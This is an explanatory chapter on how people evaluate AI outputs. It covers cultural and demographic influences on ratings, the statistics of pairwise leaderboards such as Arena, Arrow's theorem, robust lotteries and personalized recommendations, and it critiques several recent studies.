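Evaluators often combine blinding with random ordering. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical experts compared answers without knowing which systems had written them, and a program randomized the order of the answers. The experts also judged accuracy, completeness and three other qualities separately. Separate judgments show whether a system won for its accuracy or only for its completeness, but they don't stop an expert who likes an answer's confident tone from rating it higher on all five qualities.

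Hiding the author does not reduce a preference for bold text or flattery, because evaluators can still see the style. It can also fail if they recognize a system from its usual style. And it is the wrong remedy when authorship is part of what people want to judge, as it may be for the condolence note.

Showing answers in random order prevents position from favouring one system, but it doesn't remove the bias from individual votes. If a tenth of voters always choose the answer on the left, their votes are effectively coin tosses between the systems, which makes the systems look more alike than they are. This seems to be a minor problem on compar:IA, where answers in the first position won 49.9% of the votes.

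Giving every answer the same format is safe only if the format doesn't matter for the task. Removing the numbered steps from a recipe, for example, makes it worse. Asking a third person to judge also has a drawback, because that person may not know relevant facts, such as whether a bereaved family is religious.

Adding evaluators helps when their biases differ. For example, ratings from people who like emoji and people who dislike them partly cancel out in an average. But adding evaluators doesn't remove a bias that most of them share.

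## How culture enters evaluation

People who live in the same place pick up norms, knowledge and habits from one another, and this shared culture can bias a whole panel's scores in the same direction. Culture can also make a score more accurate. For example, a Korean evaluator may notice that a note will offend Korean readers when the rest of the panel thinks it is fine.

### Six routes from culture to a score

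Suppose evaluators in several countries rate two condolence notes. Note A is long and promises to pray for the family, while Note B is short and offers help at work.

The evaluators may understand the request differently. Those from an office where one person usually writes for everyone may expect the note to speak for the team and mark both notes down for saying "I", which would not occur to evaluators from an office where each colleague writes separately.

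Norms of politeness and directness also differ. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Korean professional emails to a superior often begin with a remark about the season or the weather. Korean also has elaborate honorifics, so a Korean version of note B could get every fact right and still insult a senior colleague. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that speakers of French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to find a direct refusal impolite, so they may dislike a chatbot's blunt "no" even when refusing is right.

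For *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) tried to vary style without varying content. They had a language model write 48 short conversations, each with five possible replies that make the same point. In one, someone who failed an exam describes a new study routine, proudly in some replies and humbly in others. People from eight countries chose the most appropriate reply. Their expectations depended on the relationship as well as the country. Indian evaluators, for example, expected more gratitude at work than within a family.

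Moral and religious values affect what people think a condolence note is for. Someone who believes that prayer helps the dead may consider note A's promise the most useful sentence in either note, and someone who doesn't may find it presumptuous.

Evaluators also need to know local customs. Suppose note B also offered to send flowers. Flowers are common at many Christian funerals but not at Jewish ones, so an evaluator who doesn't know this might praise the offer as thoughtful even if a Jewish family would find it awkward.

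An evaluator reading in a second language may miss a clumsy phrase. A system may also write worse in some languages than in others, which is one reason rankings can differ by language. In the multilingual tests, evaluators judged the supporting information in the model's answers to be better in English than in Farsi.

Finally, people use rating scales differently. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of the scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. A Japanese rater who gives note A a 3 and an American who gives it a 5 may have the same opinion of it.

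### Bias or a different audience

Whether these influences are biases depends on whose reaction the evaluation is meant to measure. If the criterion is whether the note would comfort a devout Brazilian family, the fact that devout Brazilians like the prayer is evidence that it would.

| Influence | Helps the judgement if | Distorts it if |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the request | The user has the same customs as the evaluator | The user meant something else |
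| Politeness and directness | The recipient has the same expectations | The recipient has different ones |
| Moral and religious values | The criterion is how people with these values would react | The criterion is accuracy or clarity |
| Local facts | The evaluator knows the relevant customs | The evaluator guesses |
| Fluency | The evaluator reads the language as well as the recipient does | The evaluator misses mistakes or nuances |
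| Use of the scale | Never | Someone compares scores across countries |

The last row is the easiest to deal with. Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem because they don't use a scale. Reference items, which help when standards rise over time, also help here if every group rates the same reference notes. Suppose Japanese evaluators give the reference notes an average of 3.2 and a new system 3.5, while American evaluators give the notes 4.1 and the system 4.2. The new system is further ahead of the reference notes in Japan, although its score there is lower. This works only if the reference notes are equally good for both audiences, which is hard to guarantee after translation.

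Evaluators can also judge on behalf of people whose tastes they don't share. For *PLURAL*, a data set about values in different countries, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of values commonly held in their country. They deliberately didn't ask which answer people agreed with. A secular Brazilian, for example, can correctly say that many Brazilians would welcome a prayer. But people can be wrong about what others in their country value, and a question about what is typical invites stereotypes. A developer who wants to know what Brazilians prefer should therefore ask a representative sample of them directly.

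### Preferences for answers that nobody is shown

Even a perfectly chosen panel can judge only the answers it is shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied how much this matters. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom" or a request for a headline about a holiday in Miami, and chose the best of four short answers to each.

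Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the answers. One was its default reply. For the others, the researchers told the model to reflect different perspectives on some dimension of values, then selected three by hand and labelled two of them as opposite poles and one as balanced. Most of the sets varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had derived from the World Values Survey:

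- *Traditional or secular-rational*: traditional values stress religion, family ties and respect for authority, while secular-rational values stress reason and openness to social change.
- *Survival or self-expression*: survival values stress economic and physical security, while self-expression values stress individual autonomy, tolerance and having a say in decisions.

Each choice scored 1 for the secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for the balanced answer and 0 for the traditional or survival answer. Averaging these numbers gave each person a score on both dimensions. In every country the scores clustered around the balanced point, but substantial numbers of people leaned towards each of the four combinations of values.

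The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests in their own words, and an AI judge scored the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people had scores at or above the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less consistently. In Hindi, some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

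The 41% is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because it leaves out every choice of the default answer. People picked the default 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded it because it usually leaned towards self-expression or secular-rational values, so including it would have given one side two answers. But someone with a traditional score may have been happy with the default most of the time.

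Leaving out the default also means each score is based on few choices. If the requests were evenly divided between the two dimensions, a typical person made about seven choices on each, and perhaps half of those were for the default. If people with no preference picked at random among the other three answers, four times per dimension, only 23% of them would get exactly the balanced score on a given dimension. If the models' lowest scores were exactly at the balanced point, about 38% of these random choosers would count as matching the models, close to the 41% in the study.

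The evidence that the models' answers resemble each other is stronger. When a model wrote four answers to the same request in the usual way, each independently, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time.

This limits what evaluators can express. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four answers are secular, a devout evaluator picks the kindest, and the developer records a preference for a secular answer. Recruiting more devout evaluators would only add more such votes. A vote for "both are bad", where a site offers one, doesn't record what is missing. Adding other models to the comparison doesn't help much if they all lean the same way.

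The remedy is to ask for answers that differ. Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write all four answers at once and to "represent diverse values". Once the model has written a secular answer, it is less likely to write another. The share of sets that included a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share that included a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither kind of answer.

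The researchers also tested whether a model could learn a particular set of values from such answers. After fine-tuning on answers produced in the usual way, even by 21 different models, the model's new answers expressed the intended values better than its old ones only about as often as chance would predict. When the training answers were deliberately varied, the model's new answers were better about 70% to 90% of the time. An AI judge, rather than people, chose the preferred answers for training and scored the results. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn a preference from varied answers, but not yet that traditional users would be happier with the trained model.

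Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public data set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 requests, so other researchers can see how opinions on the same answers differ. The method still relies on a language model to determine what counts as diverse, so any kind of answer the model never generates will be missing.

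Polished writing can also hide a preference for one's own culture. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), readers chose between morals for a story. When people wrote all the options, readers favoured morals from their own culture. But readers preferred AI-written morals to human-written ones in every condition, even though the AI-written morals varied less across languages. So a preference for an AI answer doesn't show that it fits the reader's culture best.

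### Variation within countries and between them

In the World Values Survey, Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions account for much of the variation between countries. Zhang and colleagues found that the same didn't hold for everyday requests to a chatbot. The spread of scores looked much the same in all five countries, and most of the variation was within countries.

Agarwal and colleagues' findings seem to contradict this. They took 500 people's answers to an international survey of values, 100 each from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and trained a simple program to guess each person's country. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

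Both results can be true. They cover partly different countries, and surveys of values ask about God and abortion, on which countries differ more than on headlines about Miami. The program also used all of a person's answers together. Many small differences can add up to a reliable clue about where someone lives, even if people within each country disagree widely on every question. An evaluator's judgment of one condolence note gives only one small clue.

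Socio-demographic differences matter too. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) examined how closely language models' values match those of individual Europeans. Where people lived and their socio-demographic characteristics explained similar amounts of the variation. The paper still found differences between countries after accounting for the make-up of each population.

Members of smaller communities can also disagree with each other. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), members of five African communities rated how well AI-generated stories fitted their own culture. Agreement was 0.81 among Hausa raters but only 0.33 among Xichangana raters, on a scale where 1 means identical ratings. One Xichangana evaluator therefore could not represent the others on this question, though one Hausa evaluator perhaps could.

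### Inferring a person's judgement from a group's

The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. Suppose 60 of 100 readers in one country prefer note A, the one with the prayer, and 40 of 100 in another do. This 20-percentage-point difference is large, and a publisher choosing one note for each country should take it into account.

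Knowing a reader's country is much less useful for predicting what that particular reader will choose. Guessing the most common choice in the reader's country is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess made knowing nothing about the reader, and is still wrong for about 80 of the 200 readers. Two readers from the same country agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and two from different countries 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Country explains only 4% of the variation in choices.

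For the same reason, a very small panel is weak evidence about a country. With three readers from each country, there is a 46% chance that the second country's panel will seem at least as keen on the prayer as the first's. With 100 readers from each, this would almost never happen. Havaldar and colleagues had only three evaluators per country. To allow for disagreement, they accepted a range of replies for each country instead of one correct reply, but with so few people, the ranges may describe the evaluators better than their countries.

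### How much group membership explains

Several studies have found that ratings differ between demographic groups. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), 262 Americans rated how offensive online comments were on a scale from 1 to 5. Black participants rated the comments about 0.3 points higher than White participants did, and people over 60 also tended to find them more offensive. Men's and women's ratings didn't differ significantly. In a separate task, Black participants rated the same emails as more polite than other groups did.

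Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the offensiveness ratings and found no reliable effect of race, age or any other characteristic on its own. The results differ because Pei and Jurgens's analysis accounted for how offensive each comment was but not for how strict each person was. Each participant rated about 50 comments, so one strict person's ratings could be mistaken for evidence that their whole group is strict.

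However, Maurer and colleagues used a cautious method that pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero, so modest group differences could still exist. They also found effects that depended on the text. Hateful words in a comment raised ratings more among older participants. In another data set, women may have been more offended than men by slurs about prostitution.

This may explain why Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did find group differences in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, even though their analysis accounted for individual strictness. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to requests about gender. Men found the answers less toxic and less stereotyped than women did. Conservatives found them more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than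 White participants did. People aged 51 to 60 found them less helpful than people under 31 did. The researchers don't highlight any effect of country. Agreement on toxicity was low within every group they examined (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44).

Another way to test how much groups matter is to predict individual ratings. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues trained a program on 111,780 judgements by 5,002 Americans of whether online comments were toxic. The program learned each person's habits from their past judgements. Adding their gender, age, education or sexual orientation didn't significantly improve its predictions. It did just as well when the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

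Demographics had little room to improve predictions in that test, because someone's past judgements may already reflect the influence of their age or gender. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) therefore also predicted the ratings of people the program had never seen, on five tasks that included rating politeness and offensiveness. Adding their age, gender, race and education to the text hardly improved the predictions. These details did help for people the program had seen before, but mainly when someone's combination of them was unique and so identified that person.

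Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain how group differences can be real and still predict individuals poorly. They divide a judgement into three parts:

judgement = baseline for the text + shift for the person's group + personal remainder

The personal remainder is usually much larger than the group's shift, but it shrinks when judgments are averaged. If its typical size for one person is σ, its typical size in an average of *n* people is σ/√*n*. In the example of the two countries, that is about 49 percentage points for one reader and 4.9 for an average of 100, while the gap between the countries stays at 20 points. Averages therefore reveal a gap that is hard to see in single choices.

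In the three data sets that Wang and colleagues examined, no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in ratings of the same text. People from the same group agreed with each other at most 3.1 percentage points more often than people from different groups. Telling language models about the raters' backgrounds did little to improve their predictions of individual ratings but clearly improved their predictions of the average rating.

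A small study can easily miss differences of this size. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat and colleagues, 2025), 57 people compared harmful or biased AI answers with versions that another model had rewritten to remove the harm. They chose the rewritten version 67% of the time, and their location, first language and experience with AI had no significant effect on this overall figure.

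Native English speakers chose the rewritten version 69% of the time and non-native speakers 64%. With so few people, the margin of error for this difference is at least ±7 points, so the true difference could be zero or larger than most of those Wang and colleagues found. All the participants worked for the same multinational company, which probably made them more alike than people from their countries generally are.

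When participants were asked specifically which version was fairer, first language and location did have a significant effect. Non-native speakers were less likely to choose the rewritten version. This result comes from only three examples, one of them about marriage, and answers varied widely between examples. When participants judged how well the rewriting had removed the harm, 98% favoured the new version in an example about moral values but only 9% in one about patriotism.

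Evaluators' group membership seems to matter most when an output concerns their group or something it cares about. Their backgrounds hardly matter for checking the word count of a condolence note. If the note promises prayer, however, the developer should have enough devout and secular people judge that promise, and should ask them about their faith instead of inferring it from their nationality.

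### Who writes the questions

Culture can also enter before any evaluator sees an output, when people choose the tasks and write the guidelines. Oh and colleagues argue that most of these choices reflect English-speaking, Western norms, even in tests that don't seem cultural. One standard task is to classify beer reviews as positive or negative, which is of little use where alcohol is prohibited. Tests rarely cover polishing the English of non-native speakers, although millions of people need this. Developers who choose tasks based on what users already request still have this problem if most of those users live in the United States and other Western countries.

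The criteria can also reflect one culture's preferences. Oh and colleagues cite research suggesting that Western readers prefer concise, linear writing, while some East Asian traditions favour a more roundabout style. A rubric that gives points for "getting to the point" will therefore favour note B wherever it is used. If evaluators in Seoul and São Paulo follow the rubric carefully, they will agree with evaluators in Chicago, and the developer may wrongly conclude that readers everywhere value brevity.

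Guidelines about harm raise the same difficulty. Western developers often define fairness in terms of race or skin tone, so evaluators who follow their definitions may have no category for an insult about caste. Oh and colleagues cite a study in which people in the United States, Britain, Australia, Singapore and South Africa disagreed significantly about what counts as hate speech, so there is no single English-speaking norm to correct for.

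Most of this evidence consists of plausible examples, which don't show how much each choice changes the scores. Oh and colleagues provide a measurement for MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. They report that 28% of it requires culturally sensitive knowledge, and that taking this into account can change how systems rank. The other 72% doesn't require such knowledge, and someone who doesn't know American law may still be a good judge of a proof.

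The philosopher Rebecca Johnson (2026) argues in *Measuring the Machine* that benchmarks shape what AI models appear to be and risk entrenching narrow cultural outlooks. She proposes describing which values a model expresses, and how they compare with the range of people's values, instead of giving a single verdict. This would give a buyer more information than a single number. But someone must still choose which values to ask about, and a buyer who has to pick one system will still need a verdict.

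Letting future users propose answers and criteria before the questions are final is more useful than moving the designers to another country, which would only replace one set of assumptions with another. Before their large survey, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller study with about 200 people in each country. Participants could describe the answer they wanted if none of those offered suited them, and their replies helped the researchers decide which dimensions of values to test. The requests still started out in English, and the researchers dropped some that made no sense elsewhere, such as one about the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

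### The charge of relativism

A critic may argue that if the same note can be considerate in Amsterdam and cold in Seoul, then "good" only means "liked locally", and nobody can criticize an output that suits local taste.

But much of what evaluators judge doesn't vary with the audience. If the memorial is on 12 June, a note that gives the date as 13 June is wrong for every reader, and anyone who relies on it will miss the memorial. Culture affects how the date should be written, because most Americans will read "6/12" as 12 June and most Britons will read it as 6 December, but it doesn't change when the memorial takes place. An evaluator who marks the wrong date as correct has made a mistake, even if everyone else in their country would have made the same one.

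Claims about an audience can also be false. An evaluator who is sure that most readers in Seoul would love the note may be wrong, whether the evaluator lives in Amsterdam or in Seoul.

The critic is right that some questions have no answer until someone names an audience. Whether a promise of prayer is comforting is probably one of them. But knowing what an audience likes doesn't settle what a system should write. Oh and colleagues say they aren't asking anyone to accept every cultural norm uncritically. Suppose most people in some town expect a condolence note to name the dead man's sons and leave out his daughters. An evaluator from the town can report this expectation accurately, and a developer can still decide that the system should name the daughters, who live in the town too and may well agree with the developer.

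## Combining conflicting judgements into one score

A leaderboard combines the votes of people with different languages, faiths and tastes into one number per system. That number depends on what share of the votes comes from each group. Suppose 70% of a site's voters write in English and prefer system A to system B by 60 to 40, while the other 30% write in Polish and prefer B by 80 to 20. A gets 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48% of the votes, so B wins with 52%. A year later, 80% of the voters write in English. A now wins with 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%, although the systems and each group's preferences are the same as before.

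A different model takes the lead when English speakers make up 75% of the voters. Arena doesn't control this mix, because its voters are whoever visits the site. More votes from the same mix wouldn't make the result any more relevant to a company whose customers all write in Polish.

### What pairwise totals leave out

Even a site whose voters perfectly represent its users can lose important information when it adds up their votes. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, show this with two imaginary populations who rank six models, a to f, from best to worst:

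- In the first population, 60% of people rank them abcdef and 40% rank them fedcba.
- The second population consists of ten equal groups, with the rankings abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda and acdfeb.

In both populations, the model that comes earlier in the alphabet wins every pairwise comparison 60 to 40, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks the six models in alphabetical order. Suppose that users then try the top three, a, b and c. In the first population, 40% of people find only the three models they like least, and their favourite is ranked last. In the second, everyone finds their favourite among the three.

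These populations produce identical totals, so no formula that uses only the totals can distinguish them. A site would also need to know which votes came from the same person, so it would have to ask each person about several pairs and keep their answers together.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test for whether a list leaves out a large group. A list of *k* models is *locally stable* unless more than 1/*k* of users prefer the same unlisted model to everything on the list. The first population's top three fails because 40% of people, more than the limit of one third, prefer f to a, b and c. The list passes if f replaces c.

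To check whether Arena's ranking fails this test, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users of 20 leading models. They took the 20 largest categories of request on Arena, treated each category's ranking of the models as typical of one group, and generated users whose rankings varied around it. When users within a group were very alike, the Bradley-Terry lists of the top four and top five models failed. With more variation only the top five failed, and with a lot of variation every list passed. This suggests a modest problem, though real users may differ from the simulated ones.

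Their own method, which chooses each person's comparisons based on earlier answers, passed every time. Its mathematical guarantee is much weaker than this result. For a single list of *k* models, it ensures only that no more than about 16/*k* of users would prefer any one model outside the list, so it guarantees nothing for lists of 16 models or fewer.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Sometimes majorities contradict each other. Suppose equal numbers of students, teachers and parents rank three systems:

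| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A | B | C |
| Teachers | B | C | A |
| Parents | C | A | B |

Students and parents prefer system A to B, students and teachers prefer B to C, and teachers and parents prefer C to A. Every system loses to another by two to one, so no ranking agrees with all three results. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. The Bradley-Terry model would give the three systems equal ratings and predict that each has a 50% chance of winning any comparison, but the preferred system in each pair actually wins 67% of the time.

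With only A and B on the leaderboard, A would have led by 120 points. Adding C removes that lead, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. *Better than Average* (2021), a study of how to compare language systems, describes a similar case but found no such cases in its real data when it used more than ten test items.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that these difficulties aren't peculiar to one way of counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions for a method that combines individual rankings:

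1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers X to Y, it ranks X above Y.
4. There is no single person whose preferences always prevail.
5. Its order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.

No method meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting fails the second, and the Bradley-Terry model fails the fifth, as adding C shows.

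The theorem concerns what a method can guarantee for *every* combination of preferences, so it doesn't imply that every ranking of models is arbitrary or that cycles are common. Real preferences may be more orderly. For example, if people differ only in how long they like answers to be, and each prefers the answer closest to their ideal length, majority votes produce no cycle.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for such order in a benchmark that records several measures for each model, treating each measure as a voter. On a test of formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate model, Qwen1.5 the fastest and GPT-3.5 the briefest, and the three measures together produced a cycle. When they searched through sets of three measures, they found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects. But in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined, the rankings in all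 57 subjects had the order that prevents cycles.

Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but fails the fifth condition, because adding a model can reverse the order of two others. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2 to a list of 15 models, GPT-3.5 overtook Claude 3 Opus. They found reversals like this in 44 subjects.

Speed and accuracy often conflict, so measures may disagree more systematically than people do. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied several voting methods to 33,000 early Arena conversations with 20 models. The rankings mostly matched Arena's, and the cycle described in the paper was among low-ranked models. This suggests that cycles are a small problem when choosing between the leading models.

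Arrow's theorem also assumes that a method uses only the order in which people rank the options. Arrow thought it made no sense to add up the strength of different people's preferences. Using grades can avoid the theorem's result, but only if evaluators use the scale in the same way, which they often don't.

Arrow called his conditions value judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most researchers in the field have moved beyond the negative reading of his theorem and study the trade-offs between conditions. For a leaderboard, giving up the fifth condition seems acceptable as long as adding new models rarely reverses the order of old ones.

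### Arena's votes by language

Even without a cycle, groups can disagree so much that an overall ranking suits few of them. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, argue that this is true of Arena's ranking. They analysed 89,193 votes with a clear winner, covering 52 models and 116 languages. Besides an overall ranking, they calculated 388 rankings for groups of at least 50 votes that shared a language, a language family, a type of task or some combination of these.

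Grouping votes by language made the spread between the best and worst models about a hundred times as wide. Moondra and colleagues also counted how many votes each ranking "covers", where a ranking covers a vote if it gave the actual winner at least a 65% chance. The overall ranking covers 21% of the votes, while a set of five rankings covers over 96%. They conclude that the vast majority of users belong to one of five "preference clusters".

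That conclusion doesn't follow, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicted it. A ranking with wide gaps and the same ranking reversed would together cover nearly every vote, even if people voted at random, because one of the two would confidently predict whichever model won. Five random orderings with wide gaps would cover about 97% of votes, since the chance that all five put the winner below the loser is 1 in 32.

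The five rankings come from Thai votes, Dutch votes on creativity, Japanese votes on mathematics, Arabic votes on code and Romanian votes on specialist knowledge. Most of the votes these rankings cover must be in other languages, so the rankings can hardly describe five communities of voters. Moondra and colleagues also measured coverage on the same votes they used to calculate the rankings.

The sharper rankings are weak evidence too, because small groups look consistent by chance. 52 models form 1,326 pairs, so if 50 people toss coins to vote on pairs picked at random, few pairs get more than one vote and hardly any votes directly contradict each other. A program can then fit most of the votes by pushing the ratings far apart. The overall ranking has a spread of 277 points. A spread a hundred times as wide would mean the top model loses to the bottom one less than once in a billion billion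 billion votes, which no realistic number of votes could establish.

To see how much of the spread was due to chance, Moondra and colleagues compared the language groups with random groups and found much larger spreads in the language groups. This would be good evidence that language matters if the random groups were as small as the language groups, but the paper doesn't state their size. Even if the sizes matched, votes in a rare language might agree because a few people cast most of them. The data can't rule this out because they don't identify voters.

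The paper also reports that most votes are cancelled by an opposite vote on the same pair of models. The share is nearly two thirds in the abstract and 72.28% in the body. Either figure could arise even if all voters had the same tastes. If every voter has a 64% chance of choosing A over B, about 36 of every 100 votes go to B and cancel 36 of the votes for A, so 72% of the votes cancel out. Closely matched models produce even more cancelling votes, and Moondra and colleagues acknowledge that Arena pairs similar models more often.

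Another claim in the abstract is that the top 50 models are almost interchangeable, with none having more than a 53% chance of beating another. But in the paper's overall ranking, the first model is 268 points ahead of the 50th. This lead gives it an 82% chance of beating the 50th on the usual Elo scale, or 66% with the conversion in the paper's appendix.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also groups Arena votes by language, gives better evidence that language matters. For the five pairs of models on which the groups differed most, two groups picked at random favoured different models 42% to 47% of the time. For example, non-English groups tended to prefer Gemini 2.0 Flash to a version of Claude Opus 4 that was stronger overall. These extreme pairs are weak evidence about typical ones. But Khalaf and colleagues also chose a mixture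 of models to suit every group, and it improved results for the worst-served group on votes they had set aside. If the differences between groups had been due to chance, they shouldn't have carried over to new votes.

Opposite votes in different languages aren't necessarily a disagreement, however, since one of the models may simply write bad Polish.

### Separate rankings

The most direct remedy is to publish a ranking for each group. A Polish publisher could then look up what Polish voters preferred. Choosing the groups is a value judgement, because it determines which disagreements the rankings show. For example, a ranking for Polish speakers still merges devout and secular Poles, who may want different condolence notes.

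Smaller groups also make rankings less reliable. If a site divides its votes evenly among 100 groups, each margin of error becomes about ten times as wide. In an example from Moondra and colleagues, which covers Italian requests for creative writing, voters preferred a Llama 4 model to GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI's o3 to an Amazon model. The program placed all four in a single order, even though nobody had compared a model from one pair with a model from the other.

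### Short lists and lotteries

A site can instead recommend a few models that suit different people. If it uses local stability, it doesn't have to define the groups beforehand, because the test applies to any set of users who share a preference. Using the test still involves a judgement about how large a group must be to deserve a place on the list. For example, a tenth of users aren't entitled to a place until the list has more than ten models. The test also counts people as well served if one model on the list suits them, even if they have to try all the others to find it.

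Moondra and colleagues report that one list of six models satisfies 61% of votes by a strict standard, compared with 21% for the top six in the overall ranking. To get these figures, they had to guess from the group rankings what voters would think of models those voters never saw. The figures therefore have the same weaknesses as the group rankings.

A lottery gives each model a probability of being the one that answers. A *maximal lottery* sets these probabilities so that no model would beat the lottery's pick more than half the time on average. For the cycle among students, teachers and parents, each model gets a probability of one third. The method also removes an incentive to crowd the leaderboard, because adding an exact copy of a model doesn't change the other models' probabilities.

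When Khalaf and colleagues calculated the maximal lottery for Arena's votes, it gave a probability of 100% to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best overall but noticeably worse in some languages. They therefore propose a *robust lottery*, which makes the win rate in the worst-served group as high as possible. This lottery divided the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

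In the opening example, if the site always uses B, its answers win only 40% of the time against A among English speakers, and if it always uses A, they win only 20% of the time against B among Polish speakers. The robust lottery uses A a quarter of the time and B three quarters of the time. If we count a model against itself as a tie, the lottery's win rate is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 40% = 42.5% against A among English speakers, and 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 50% = 42.5% against B among Polish speakers.

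These probabilities would be the same if Polish speakers made up only 1% of users. The robust lottery thus gives priority to the worst-served group, however small it is. Khalaf and colleagues let a designer soften this by limiting how far the assumed mix of groups may differ from the observed one, but someone has to set the limit. A lottery is also an odd solution when the site can see which language a person is using, because a Polish speaker would still get A's answer a quarter of the time.

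### Personal recommendations

A site with enough information about its users' tastes can choose answers for each of them separately. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* compares choosing the best of ten models' answers for each request with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro. It estimates that the chosen answer would win 54% of the time if the choice ignored who was asking, and 65% if it also took the user's tastes into account. Most of the benefit therefore comes from personalization. In a simulation, 40 votes by a user were enough to achieve more than half of the benefit from personalization.

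Generating ten answers to use one is expensive, though, and when the site had to pick a model before seeing any answers, the win rate was at most 54%. Describing the user's tastes to Gemini 2.5 Pro in the request worked better, winning 68% of the time on a set of 100 requests. Much of that gain came from a taste for links, so this method may be less useful to people who don't care about them. All these win rates are predictions from a statistical model of English-language votes from 2024 and 2025, and the AI models are now old. Nobody has yet tested the recommendations on live users.

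Personal recommendations are based on the assumption that the best answer for someone is the one they would choose. This is reasonable for jokes, but some Arena users seem to give accuracy no weight, and a site that followed their tastes would give them more wrong answers. The models recommended this way averaged 63 on standard benchmarks, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A site offering medical advice should probably rule out inaccurate answers first and use people's tastes only to choose among the rest.

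### The case for one ranking

Defenders of a single ranking can also cite the result with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If one model can adapt to the tastes people describe to it, people with different tastes don't need different models. The ranking could then focus on abilities that instructions can't supply, such as writing correct Polish.

A single ranking may also be fairly accurate even if its assumptions are false. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied 1.8 million Arena votes and found that giving each model one score produces the wrong odds when two closely related models are compared. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, whereas their results against other models implied 60.3%. This is probably because near-copies differ in few respects, so the better one wins more consistently. Correcting for this barely changed the order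 of the leaderboard. The error therefore matters little to a buyer who wants a good model, but it matters to a developer who wants to know how much a new version improves on the old one. The correction only dealt with similarity between models, so it doesn't show that the order would stay the same with a different mix of voters.

A single ranking also makes it harder for developers to choose a flattering comparison. With 389 rankings, many developers could find one in which their model comes first, and a ranking such as "best for creative writing in Dutch" may be based on very few votes.

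But a single ranking isn't neutral between groups. Counting every vote equally gives the most influence to the people who visit the site most often, and a hospital in Warsaw has no particular reason to care about that mix. A site could keep its overall ranking and also publish the results for each large group, with margins of error, so that buyers can apply their own weights. Buyers would often need only a rough idea of who their users are. In the opening example, A is the better choice if more than 75% of a company's users speak English, and B is better if fewer do.

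## What AI judges can take over, and what people should still decide

Publishing results for every large group takes many votes, and people's votes are slow and expensive to collect. AI judges are far cheaper. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had two language models score 2,000 answers for $77.81, about four cents an answer. They estimate that three human scores per answer would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. An AI judge also doesn't get tired while applying a rubric with forty criteria, and it can rescore everything overnight if the criteria change.

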